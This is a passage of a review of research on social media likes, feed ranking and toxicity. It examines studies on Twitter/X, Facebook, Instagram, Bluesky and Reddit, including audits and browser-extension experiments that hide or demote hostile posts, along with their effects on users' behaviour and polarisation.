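*The effect of social approval on perceptions following social media message sharing* (Walther, Lew and colleagues, 2022) tested whether likes can also change what people believe. The experiment took place on Twitter itself with 622 people, shortly before the 2020 US presidential election.

The researchers invented news stories about fictitious California politicians, labelled as Democrats or Republicans. In one story, a politician turned up apparently drunk at a hospital and mocked face coverings made by sick children. In another, a politician paid for protective equipment. Participants read two positive or two negative stories, and 493 of them retweeted one with a short comment. Twenty research assistants then secretly gave each retweet 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 likes. Even five was a lot, because in a small pilot study 83% of people's recent tweets had received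 one like or none. Within about a week, participants rated the politician on a nine-point scale.

Retweeting a story had no more effect on people's opinions than reading it. Among people who had shared a negative story about a politician from the other party, each like lowered their rating of the politician by about 0.07 points, so 20 likes lowered it by 1.4 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 2.4). Likes made no reliable difference to people who had shared a positive story or criticised their own side.

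Walther and colleagues had predicted this combination, which makes it less likely to be a fluke, but the data come from only 77 people. Another 346 dropped out or were excluded during the first part of the study. Some of them may have been reluctant to share a dubious story, so those who remained could have been unusually trusting or partisan.

The experiment is some of the best evidence that likes affect people outside a laboratory, because the researchers assigned the likes at random and the participants used their own accounts. It did not measure what the participants posted later, and someone who has come to despise a politician may be more inclined to insult them or may stop reading about them.

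### Hiding likes

If likes encourage hostility, hiding them might reduce it. On 12 June 2024, in the largest recent change of this kind, X stopped showing users which posts other people had liked. Fortune (2024) reported that the company gave privacy as its reason. Users could still see how many likes their own posts had received and who had given them, so the change did not remove the reward that Walther's theory describes.

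Making likes private could even have increased the reward. Before the change, X's head of engineering, Haofei Wang, said that public likes discouraged people from liking "edgy" content, according to Dawn's *X makes likes private to protect users* (2024). If embarrassment had kept readers from liking hostile posts, privacy would bring the people who wrote them more approval. Soon after the change, Elon Musk reported a "massive increase" in likes.

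In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that hiding who liked a post did not increase engagement with the posts people would be most embarrassed to like. They analysed 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. The accounts whose posts were considered risky to like belonged to politicians, political influencers, people listed as extremists by the Southern Poverty Law Center, and performers on the adult site OnlyFans. The comparison accounts belonged to actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers.

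Likes on the risky accounts' posts rose by 1% relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 4%. A rise that affected all accounts equally would not show up in this comparison, so Chuai and colleagues also compared likes with reposts, which remained public, on the risky accounts alone. Likes fell by 1% relative to reposts, a difference that could also be due to chance. Extremists' posts gained about 6% more likes relative to the comparison accounts, but not relative to their own reposts, so privacy is probably not the reason.

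The researchers also asked 203 X users how likely they would be to like posts on various topics. For controversial topics such as abortion and immigration, private likes raised the average answer by 3 to 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Almost half of the respondents said they first heard about the change from the survey, which may partly explain why behaviour on X changed so little.

Chuai and colleagues measured neither toxicity nor what authors posted later, and no study of hidden likes or hidden like counts seems to have measured toxicity. Such a study looks feasible. *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on an independent platform in which norms that encouraged curiosity lowered the toxicity of users' posts by roughly a tenth. Toxicity was already low, and the toxicity of comments did not differ significantly. A similar platform could show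 like counts to some authors and hide them from others. Researchers could also recruit social media users who agree to have the feedback they receive altered, as Brady and colleagues suggest.

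## Comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds

The second claim in the proposed loop is that ranking shows people more hostile posts than they would otherwise see. Twitter's ranking did this in early 2023, according to two studies that compared real users' ranked feeds with posts from the accounts they followed. Facebook's ranking also showed people more uncivil content in 2020. There is less evidence about X today, because the most recent large study measured conflict with users' values instead of hostility, and X has since replaced its ranking system.

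### Angry tweets in each feed

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American Twitter users over about two weeks in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that covered the page while it recorded the first 10 tweets in their ranked feed, so they didn't see the tweets in advance. At the same time, the researchers collected the 10 newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They left out adverts.

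Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was expressing animosity towards the other side and whether the tweet had made them feel better or worse about each side.

Readers may see anger in a tweet just because they dislike its author, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the tweets. Its answers led to the same conclusions. The table shows the readers' judgements.

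| Share of political tweets that | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed animosity towards the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

Ten political tweets from the ranked feed would include about one more angry tweet than ten from the chronological feed. But more than a third of the political tweets in the chronological feed expressed animosity, so most of the hostility would have remained without ranking.

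Milli and colleagues also give the differences in standard deviations, which are harder to interpret than the percentages and sometimes look much larger. The difference in anger among political tweets was 0.75 standard deviations. A yes-or-no measure that comes out near 50% has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, so a ten-point gap would be only 0.2 standard deviations. The 0.75 figure probably comes from a finer scale of anger or from averages for each person's feed.

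Ranked tweets left readers slightly happier (by 0.12 standard deviations), but also angrier (0.27) and slightly more anxious and sad. The researchers had predicted that readers would be happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their ranking systems bring users back. Ranked political tweets made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17) and a little better about their own (0.08). These were immediate reactions to single tweets and may not have lasted.

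Only the ranked feed included tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, which may explain part of the difference between the feeds. It may also explain why the ranked feed contained more tweets from the other side. Some of the extra animosity was therefore probably aimed at the user's own side, and users are more likely to argue with such tweets than to like them.

The participants were paid online workers who used Twitter on a computer. They were younger than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were under 35, against 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%).

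### What readers said they wanted

For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological ones (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for political tweets, what kept people on the site differed from what they said they wanted.

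One explanation is that people stop to read a quarrel and later wish they hadn't. Another is that they give respectable answers in surveys, which is why economists often trust behaviour over stated preferences. The survey data are not enough to fully distinguish these explanations, although participants had little to gain by pretending to dislike a tweet.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on these answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the 10 highest-scoring of each person's 20 or so tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, the new feed contained less anger, partisanship and animosity, and it made readers happier.

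However, almost all of the fall in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side, and it did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. Like X's penalty for negative feedback, the new feed might therefore leave hostile authors with their sympathetic audience.

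A small change to the method greatly reduced this problem. The researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without animosity instead of at random. If a user says "yes" to six tweets, "no" to six and is indifferent to eight, the "yes" tweets fill six of the ten places and tweets the user is indifferent to fill the other four. Choosing civil tweets for those four places leaves the user no worse off by their own account. This version contained much less hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

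However, the pool contained only twenty tweets, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more to choose from. A real platform could search thousands of posts for such tweets, but it would have to predict what users want from survey answers, which are much scarcer than likes and clicks.

### Toxic tweets from followed accounts

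An earlier audit avoided the problem of strangers' tweets by counting only tweets from accounts that people followed. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, recruited volunteers in France through newspapers, radio and adverts on Twitter. A browser extension recorded the tweets on the volunteers' screens, and the researchers separately downloaded what many of the accounts they followed had posted. Amplification measures how much more often Twitter displayed toxic tweets than other tweets from these accounts:

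amplification = (share of toxic tweets displayed / share of all tweets displayed − 1) × 100%

If Twitter displayed 10% of all the tweets and 15% of the toxic ones, the amplification would be 50%.

Detoxify classified about 2.2% of the tweets as toxic. Between mid-January and early February 2023, Twitter amplified toxic tweets by 48.7% (95% confidence interval 37.6% to 60.8%), which means about 33 per thousand tweets instead of 22. In the month before, the amplification was 32.0%. Amplification varied widely between participants, but it was not significantly higher for people who followed more toxic accounts.

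The baseline is everything the followed accounts posted over two weeks, which is more than anyone would read in a chronological feed. If people are ruder in the evening, when many users log in, a chronological feed would also show those users a higher share of toxic tweets than the baseline. The volunteers may not be typical users, since they chose to take part and used Twitter on a desktop computer.

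Bouchaud and colleagues also had view counts, which the studies of likes lacked. Across Twitter, toxic tweets received more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other tweets, but only 10 to 20% fewer retweets and quotes. This suggests that people who saw toxic tweets were more likely to like or reply to them.

But Twitter's ranking had selected many of those people, and it strongly favoured accounts from the user's own community, meaning a cluster of accounts that tend to follow one another. When the researchers divided Twitter into fairly small communities, only about 4% of the accounts a participant followed were in the participant's own community, but Twitter showed their tweets twice as often as would be expected from that share. Toxic tweets may therefore have reached unusually sympathetic readers.

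The findings on replies are less consistent with a system that rewarded replies. Twitter amplified tweets with moderately high reply rates but showed hardly any of those with the highest rates (above 1.67% of views). Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that Twitter eventually stopped recommending very popular tweets to make room for newer ones. The way the rate is calculated may also contribute, because a tweet that Twitter barely shows has few views, so a single reply from a friend can give it a high rate.

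Both audits are good evidence about Twitter's ranking in early 2023, but not about the system X has used since January 2026.

### Posts that conflict with users' values

The most recent large audit of X, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), studied 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a survey on 19 basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and security. The researchers used a language model to label which of these values were present in posts by the accounts participants followed, then tested which posts X was more likely to move into the ranked "For You" feed.

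X favoured posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. It demoted posts about caring, being dependable and protecting nature.

To compare this pattern with what users cared about, Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation, which measures how far two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a user ranks caring first, then nature, tradition and security. If X boosted security most, followed by tradition, caring and nature, the correlation would be −0.8. The actual average was much weaker, at −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132).

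| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they followed | About 0.30 | About 0.30 |
| Posts that ranking favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts that ranking favoured, replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, and they liked and reposted posts that did too. Only Democrats' replies went to posts that were, on average, slightly at odds with their values. Stanford HAI therefore overstates the finding when its summary says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

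Epstein and colleagues suggest that X's ranking system wrongly treats these replies as signs of interest, so it shows users more posts like the ones they argue with, and they argue with those too. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but in 2023 a reply had up to 27 times the weight of a like. At that ratio, replies would supply about two thirds of the total score if all the other interactions were likes and X's predictions matched what people did. At the August 2026 ratio of 10 to 1, they would supply about 42%.

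The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers analysed only 961 interactions, from 149 people, in the 24 hours after they collected each feed. If 6.8% were replies, there were about 65 replies, split between the two parties. X had also not published the weights it was using in 2024.

The difference between the parties may have a simpler cause. The comparison appears to use one set of amplification figures for everyone. If X favoured posts about tradition and security in every feed, the promoted content would conflict more with the values of Democrats, who tend to care less about both, even if nobody's replies had any effect. The researchers' article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff, reports that the promoted content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats, but that ratio means little because the result for Republicans was close to zero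 and changed sign in the replication.

The same article calls X's heavy weighting of replies "the smoking gun", but the journal paper leaves it to future work to test whether replies cause the mismatch. The study was observational, so no one varied how often people replied or how much their replies counted.

Conflict with a reader's values is also different from toxicity. A gentle post praising church weddings may conflict with those values, and a vicious insult from a political ally may be consistent with them. The study therefore does not show whether X's ranking made feeds more hostile in 2024.

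In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose which values their feeds should favour. The order of the resulting feeds was uncorrelated with X's ranking of the same posts. This suggests that X's ranking is closer to being unrelated to users' values than opposed to them, which is consistent with a correlation as weak as −0.15. Epstein told Stanford HAI that value-based feeds might do little more than reflect people's tastes, a drawback similar to the one Milli and colleagues found.

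### X's response

X did not reply to a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But its former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in an August 2026 post on X, writing that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts designed to make people angry), and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He said that in July X gave that predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

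Bier's admission about angry replies is arguably better evidence for Epstein and colleagues' explanation than their own 65 or so replies, because X's staff could see activity across the whole platform. However, he gave no figures to support it.

Outsiders can check part of the claim about the fix in X's August code, which gives replies to mutual followers' posts only four times the usual weight. The increase is 15 points, which may be what Bier meant by "15x". The code does not show what happened to ragebait. Bier did not explain how X had measured it, and nobody outside the company seems to have tested the claim. Any improvement may also be partly due to X's repair of the fault in the same month. The boost will also help hostile posts by mutual followers.

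### Facebook, Instagram and Bluesky

Audits compare feeds at one moment, whereas an experiment can change someone's feed for weeks and measure the effects. In the best-known example, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), researchers moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns both platforms, cooperated with the study.

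On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw less uncivil content and fewer posts with slurs. This supports the idea that Facebook's ranking was promoting hostility, and it fits the leaked documents. But on both Facebook and Instagram, people with the chronological feed also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. A chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often, which may help political pages and dubious news sites that publish all day.

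People also spent much less time on both platforms and were less active there, so the total number of hostile posts a Facebook user saw would have fallen further than the hostile share of the feed.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, 2026) describes a more recent experiment on the social network Bluesky. It compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological feed and a third that limited the influence of extreme users. The researchers built the ranking system themselves, so they knew exactly what it favoured. According to Northwestern University (2026), they designed the engagement-based feed to resemble those of X and Meta. About 6% of Bluesky posts were toxic to begin with, reports MediaCat's *Study*, and the engagement-based feed amplified political language and moral or emotional content. This suggests that ranking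 for engagement can favour heated posts even on a platform whose owner and audience differ from X's.

### Turning ranking on and off on X

The Facebook experiment could only show what happens when people lose a ranked feed they are used to. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching in both directions. In summer 2023, without X's involvement, they randomly assigned active American X users to the ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

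Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one. The study could therefore measure the effects of switching in each direction. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
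| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Turning ranking on moved people's opinions to the right, but turning it off did not move them back. The group that lost its ranked feed was larger than the group that gained one, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the lack of an effect.

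Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people start to follow accounts they discover in the ranked feed and keep following them afterwards. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts that each post 4 times a day, then discovers and follows 5 activists who each post 20 times a day. If the user returns to the chronological feed, the activists will still supply 100 of its 300 daily posts.

The data fit this account. Participants who had been moved to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists. As a result, their *chronological* feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

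However, no group went through both changes. The people who moved to the ranked feed had chosen the chronological one, and they were older, better educated and heavier users of X than the rest. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain it.

The study found that the ranked feed contained more posts from political activists than the chronological feed (27% against 22%) and far fewer from news outlets (11% against 27%). Activists' posts may well be more toxic than those of news outlets, but the study did not measure toxicity.

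If ranking led people to follow hostile accounts, some of its effect would also appear in their chronological feeds. Part of the 38% animosity that Milli and colleagues found in those feeds could therefore have come from earlier ranking. If so, their comparison understates the total effect of ranking. They acknowledge this problem, but no one has yet measured its size.

### No change in affective polarisation

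Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one. It did not change significantly over three months on Facebook and Instagram or over seven weeks on X. The estimated effects on X, measured on an index that also included partisanship, were −0.004 standard deviations for turning ranking on and 0.002 for turning it off.

This seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding that ranked political tweets made people feel worse about the other side. The two results are compatible if the feeling fades soon after someone reads the tweet. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that people's feelings about the parties tend to be stable, so a few weeks may not be long enough to change them.

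Switching feeds changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Facebook users who were switched from a ranked to a chronological feed saw less incivility but more politics and more unreliable news. Experiments that moved only hostile partisan posts up or down within X's feed changed affective polarisation, which suggests that what people see in their feed can affect polarisation even if switching the whole feed has no visible effect.

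A null result on polarisation also provides little evidence about toxicity, because people can become more willing to insult the other party's supporters in public without disliking that party any more than before.

### What users themselves posted

The loop works only if ranking changes what people write, but none of these five studies of X, Facebook and Instagram reports whether users' own posts became more or less hostile.

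| Study | Hostility in the feed | Users' own behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Anger and animosity, as judged by readers and GPT-4 | Not measured |
| Bouchaud and colleagues | Toxicity, from Detoxify | Not measured |
| Epstein and colleagues | Not measured | Likes, reposts and replies over 24 hours |
| Guess and colleagues | Incivility and slurs | Time spent and level of activity |
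| Gauthier and colleagues | Not measured | Self-reported use and accounts followed |

Epstein and colleagues came closest to studying what users write, because they looked at replies. But they analysed the values in the post that the user was replying to, not the tone of the reply.

Researchers could score participants' posts for toxicity in experiments like these with little extra work, but this would test only part of the feedback loop. Moving someone to a chronological feed changes what that person reads, but their own posts still go into other people's ranked feeds and collect about as many likes as before. If participants became more civil, the likely reason would be that they saw fewer hostile posts to copy or answer, not that they received less approval for hostility.

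To test the effect of approval, a platform would have to change how it distributes an author's posts. For example, it could choose authors at random, show their posts to followers in chronological order for several months, and compare what they write with what other authors write while the platform still ranks their posts. Only the platform could run that experiment, because a browser extension changes just the feed of the person who installs it.

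## Experiments that hide or demote hostile posts

Moving someone to a chronological feed simultaneously changes how much news, politics and hostility they see. To isolate the effect of hostility, researchers need to change only the hostile posts. Several teams have come close to this with browser extensions, and one of their experiments provides the strongest evidence that people who see less toxicity also write less of it.

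### Editing a feed in the browser

Outsiders cannot change a platform's ranking system, but they can change the page it sends to a willing user. The user installs an extension, a small program like an ad blocker, which works in four steps:

1. **Intercept.** The extension reads the posts that the platform has sent, usually before they appear on the screen.
2. **Score.** It sends the text to the researchers' server, where a classifier or language model rates each post.
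3. **Edit.** It hides some posts, moves them or inserts others, and closes any gaps.
4. **Record.** It logs what the user saw and did.

Researchers can run these experiments without the platform's cooperation or even its knowledge. The team behind one tool for running them has released its code so that others can test their own rankings, according to the University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025).

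Browser extensions do not work in phone apps, where most people use social media. The participants are volunteers who agree to let researchers record their browsing, and may not be typical. Scoring posts also takes time, and the delay could annoy people. *Perception of browser extension* (2026), a plan in the American Economic Association's register of experiments, describes a test of whether this delay affects users.

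These experiments change only the participants' feeds, as did the experiments that switched whole feeds, so hostile authors still get practically the same number of likes. The experiments can therefore test whether reading hostility makes people more hostile, but not whether authors become milder when they receive less approval.

### Six weeks without toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) studied 742 people recruited in July 2022, mostly through Twitter adverts that targeted American desktop users and did not mention toxicity. For two weeks, a browser extension only recorded what participants did. Then, without notice, for six weeks it hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants, while the other 351 saw their usual feeds.

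The extension hid any text that scored above 0.3, usually on Detoxify, so about three in ten raters would call the mildest hidden posts toxic. That cut-off is low, but most of the hidden material probably scored far above it. The content the platforms sent the first group had an average score of 0.064. Hiding 6.6% of it lowered the average to 0.017, so the hidden items must have averaged about 0.73.

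The toxicity people saw on their computers therefore fell by 73%. They also used their phones, so the researchers estimate that the extension hid only 4.4% of everything they would have seen on Twitter and 2.8% on Facebook. The platforms' ranking systems do not seem to have adjusted, because the posts they sent to the two groups remained equally toxic.

The table gives the effects per person per day, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

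| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of active use | −1.3 (−2.1 to −0.5) | −0.4 (−2.3 to 1.6) | −0.6 (−1.1 to −0.1) |
| Adverts | −2.3 (−3.1 to −1.5) | −0.6 (−1.2 to 0.1) | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −0.6 (−0.8 to −0.3) | −0.6 (−0.9 to −0.3) | Not measured |
| Likes, posts and reposts | −0.5 (−1.1 to 0.0) | 0.5 (−0.6 to 1.6) | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.3) |
| Average toxicity of what users wrote | −0.011 (−0.02 to just below 0) | −0.019 (−0.031 to −0.007) | −0.037 (−0.106 to 0.032) |

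### What the participants wrote

The last row is the most relevant to how toxicity spreads. The extension never hid participants' own posts, yet the average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The estimate for YouTube is too imprecise to be informative, because few participants commented there.

The fall on Twitter equals the effect of two posts in every hundred scoring 0.05 instead of 1. It is ten times the largest change that Jiang and colleagues found after unusual reactions to a tweet, but their scores came from Perspective and are not directly comparable. The effect was stronger among people who had seen more toxicity than average before the hiding began.

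This is causal evidence of contagion, which the network studies could not provide. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, so similar friends or shared news cannot explain the difference. The extension also left the mix of topics in the feeds almost unchanged. Of 26 topics, only two, personal finance and films and television, took up a significantly different share, and one or two such differences would be expected by chance. Seeing less politics therefore does not explain why the participants were calmer. The result also held when the researchers accounted for the similarity between one person's posts on different days.

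But the experiment does not show how the toxicity spread. People may have copied the insults they saw or retaliated against them, and hiding insults would reduce both. Participants also opened 24% fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter, so they probably saw fewer arguments to join. Comparing their original posts with their replies would help distinguish copying from retaliation, because retaliation should mostly affect the replies.

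At the end of the study, the two groups gave similar toxicity ratings to seven sample posts. This suggests that exposure to toxic posts had not also made toxicity seem normal, but the evidence is weak because only about half of the participants answered the survey.

Approval could still have contributed. On the Japanese question-and-answer site, toxicity rose only among people who had seen toxic posts with likes. The extension hid toxic posts along with their likes, so the experiment could not separate their effects. A version that hid only the like counts could do so.

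### The commercial incentive

People spent 9% less time on Facebook and 7% less on YouTube when the extension hid toxic posts. The change in time spent on Twitter could be due to chance, though people opened the site less often. They also saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook and about 6% fewer on Twitter, where the result was of borderline statistical significance. These figures include any adverts the extension hid, so hiding adverts cannot explain the fall.

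Random assignment matters here too, because heavy users see more of everything, including toxic posts. A correlation between exposure to toxicity and time spent online would therefore not show that toxicity keeps people online.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that the two companies lost $440 in advertising revenue, or about 60 cents per participant over six weeks. At that rate, a platform with hundreds of millions of users would lose a large sum. Higher advertising prices might make up for it. Zuckerberg has argued that advertisers don't want to appear next to angry content, but there is little evidence of how much more they would pay to avoid it. On Twitter, the price of a thousand advert views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Musk's takeover had worried many advertisers, but had risen to $2.23 by 2024.

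Participants shifted much of the time they saved to other sites. Their combined use of the three platforms fell by about 2.3 minutes a day, while their use of 38 related sites, where the extension hid nothing, rose by 1.8 minutes (0.2 to 3.4), mostly on other social media such as Reddit. A company that hides toxic posts on its own may therefore lose users' time to its rivals, whereas a rule that applied to every platform would leave users fewer alternatives.

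Participants also posted 31% less and reposted 61% less from the Twitter app on their phones, where the extension did nothing. On their computers, likes, posts and reposts on Twitter hardly changed. The researchers read the phone result as a sign that people did not simply switch devices. But such a large effect where the extension did nothing is hard to believe, and it may mean that some of the estimates are less certain than their standard errors indicate. Under a more cautious calculation, the overall fall in engagement became borderline significant, while the fall in users' own toxicity remained significant.

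The study also lacked a group whose extension hid harmless posts at random. Platforms choose posts because they expect people to react to them, so removing 7% of any ranked feed might make it less absorbing. The researchers reply that in an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, showing Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources did not reduce their time on the site. This is some evidence that changing a feed does not in itself reduce use, but a random-hiding group would have directly tested the effect of removing posts.

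### Curiosity about toxic posts

A separate survey experiment provides further evidence that toxicity itself attracts attention. The researchers showed posts to 4,120 people and varied how many were toxic. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, compared with an average of about 34%. Clicking took time and earned them nothing extra.

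The researchers also asked people how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. There were signs that people wanted more money for reading a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests they disliked it. Swearing made no significant difference to the amount they wanted, and people found the post with swearing more entertaining than a similar one without it.

People can therefore click on a post out of curiosity and still wish they had not seen it. A ranking system that counts the click as interest will show them more posts like it. The browser experiment is consistent with this, since hiding toxic posts clearly reduced how often people opened comments but had no clear effect on likes and reposts. Toxic posts may hold readers' attention without winning their authors much approval. If so, platforms could have a strong commercial incentive to keep such posts even where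 people get little social reward for writing them.

### More loneliness

Hiding toxic posts may not make people happier. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) repeated the six-week experiment with 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations among people whose extension hid toxic posts, relative to the other participants. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

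This time, a comparison group used an extension that hid a similar proportion of harmless posts at random. Their mental health did not change, so a disrupted feed alone did not cause the harm. The largest effect was on loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Most of the hidden political posts with an identifiable side came from the user's own side. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from celebrities and organisations. The researchers suggest that the extension cut people off from what their friends were arguing about.

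The result is surprisingly large, so it needs to be replicated. The researchers compare it with a study in which leaving Facebook altogether for four weeks improved well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations. The result does help explain contagion, because if much of the toxicity people see comes from their own side, they have plenty of allies to copy, as the Israeli study of political allies suggested.

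### Moving partisan hostility up and down

Hiding toxic posts also hides swearing about non-political subjects such as football. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) targeted political hostility instead, and moved posts without removing any. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. An invented example is "They're traitors. Never work with them, never trust them, and jail their leaders." Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

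The study involved 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. For the first three days, their feeds stayed the same. Over the next seven, the researchers ran two experiments, each with its own control group. The first, with 727 people, pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so treated users saw 91% fewer of them. The second, with 529 people, added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds, which increased exposure by 23%.

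An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives the results in detail. All scales in the table run from 0 to 100, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
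| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

Two points of warmth is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party change in three years. Each of the two results for warmth was only just statistically significant, but separate experiments would be unlikely to produce by chance effects that were similar in size, opposite in direction, and both in the direction the researchers expected.

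Surprisingly, a 23% increase had about as much effect as a 91% decrease. The confidence intervals are wide, so the true effects may differ. The added posts also all matched the user's politics, whereas some of the hostile posts already in the feed probably attacked the user's own side. Users might come to dislike the other party more from seeing allies attack it than from seeing it attack their own side.

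The anger and sadness did not last until the survey after the experiment. If anger leads people to write hostile posts, the effect may therefore be strongest in replies they write immediately.

Piccardi and colleagues did not report whether participants' own posts became more or less hostile. They found that political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but that hostile political posts got no more than other political posts. For this kind of hostility, that counts against the first claim in the loop.

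Neither experiment significantly changed how much time people spent on X or how often they liked or reposted. The researchers acknowledge that a larger study might find differences, but they expect any effect to be small.

### Five rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The experiment included 9,386 people and ran from September 2024 to February 2025. It tested five new ranking methods, three chosen from a competition the researchers held and two of their own. A browser extension applied one of the five to each treated user's feeds on all three platforms, while a control group of 2,729 people kept the usual rankings.

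| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and also moves down insults, outrage and attacks on identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
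| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds reliable news on topics that interest the user | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1-point change in Piccardi and colleagues' study, but that figure measures only increased warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 points came from people cooling towards their own.

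Only one of the five rankings demoted toxic posts, so the overall result mostly reflects the effect of adding or promoting better ones. Promoting constructive posts significantly reduced polarisation only when the ranking also demoted toxic ones. The demotion may therefore have mattered, but the difference between those two rankings was too small to distinguish from chance.

The results also depend on who stayed in the study. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the last survey. The researchers found no sign that the people who left differed from those who stayed. Still, six months is a long time to keep an unfamiliar extension in a browser, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

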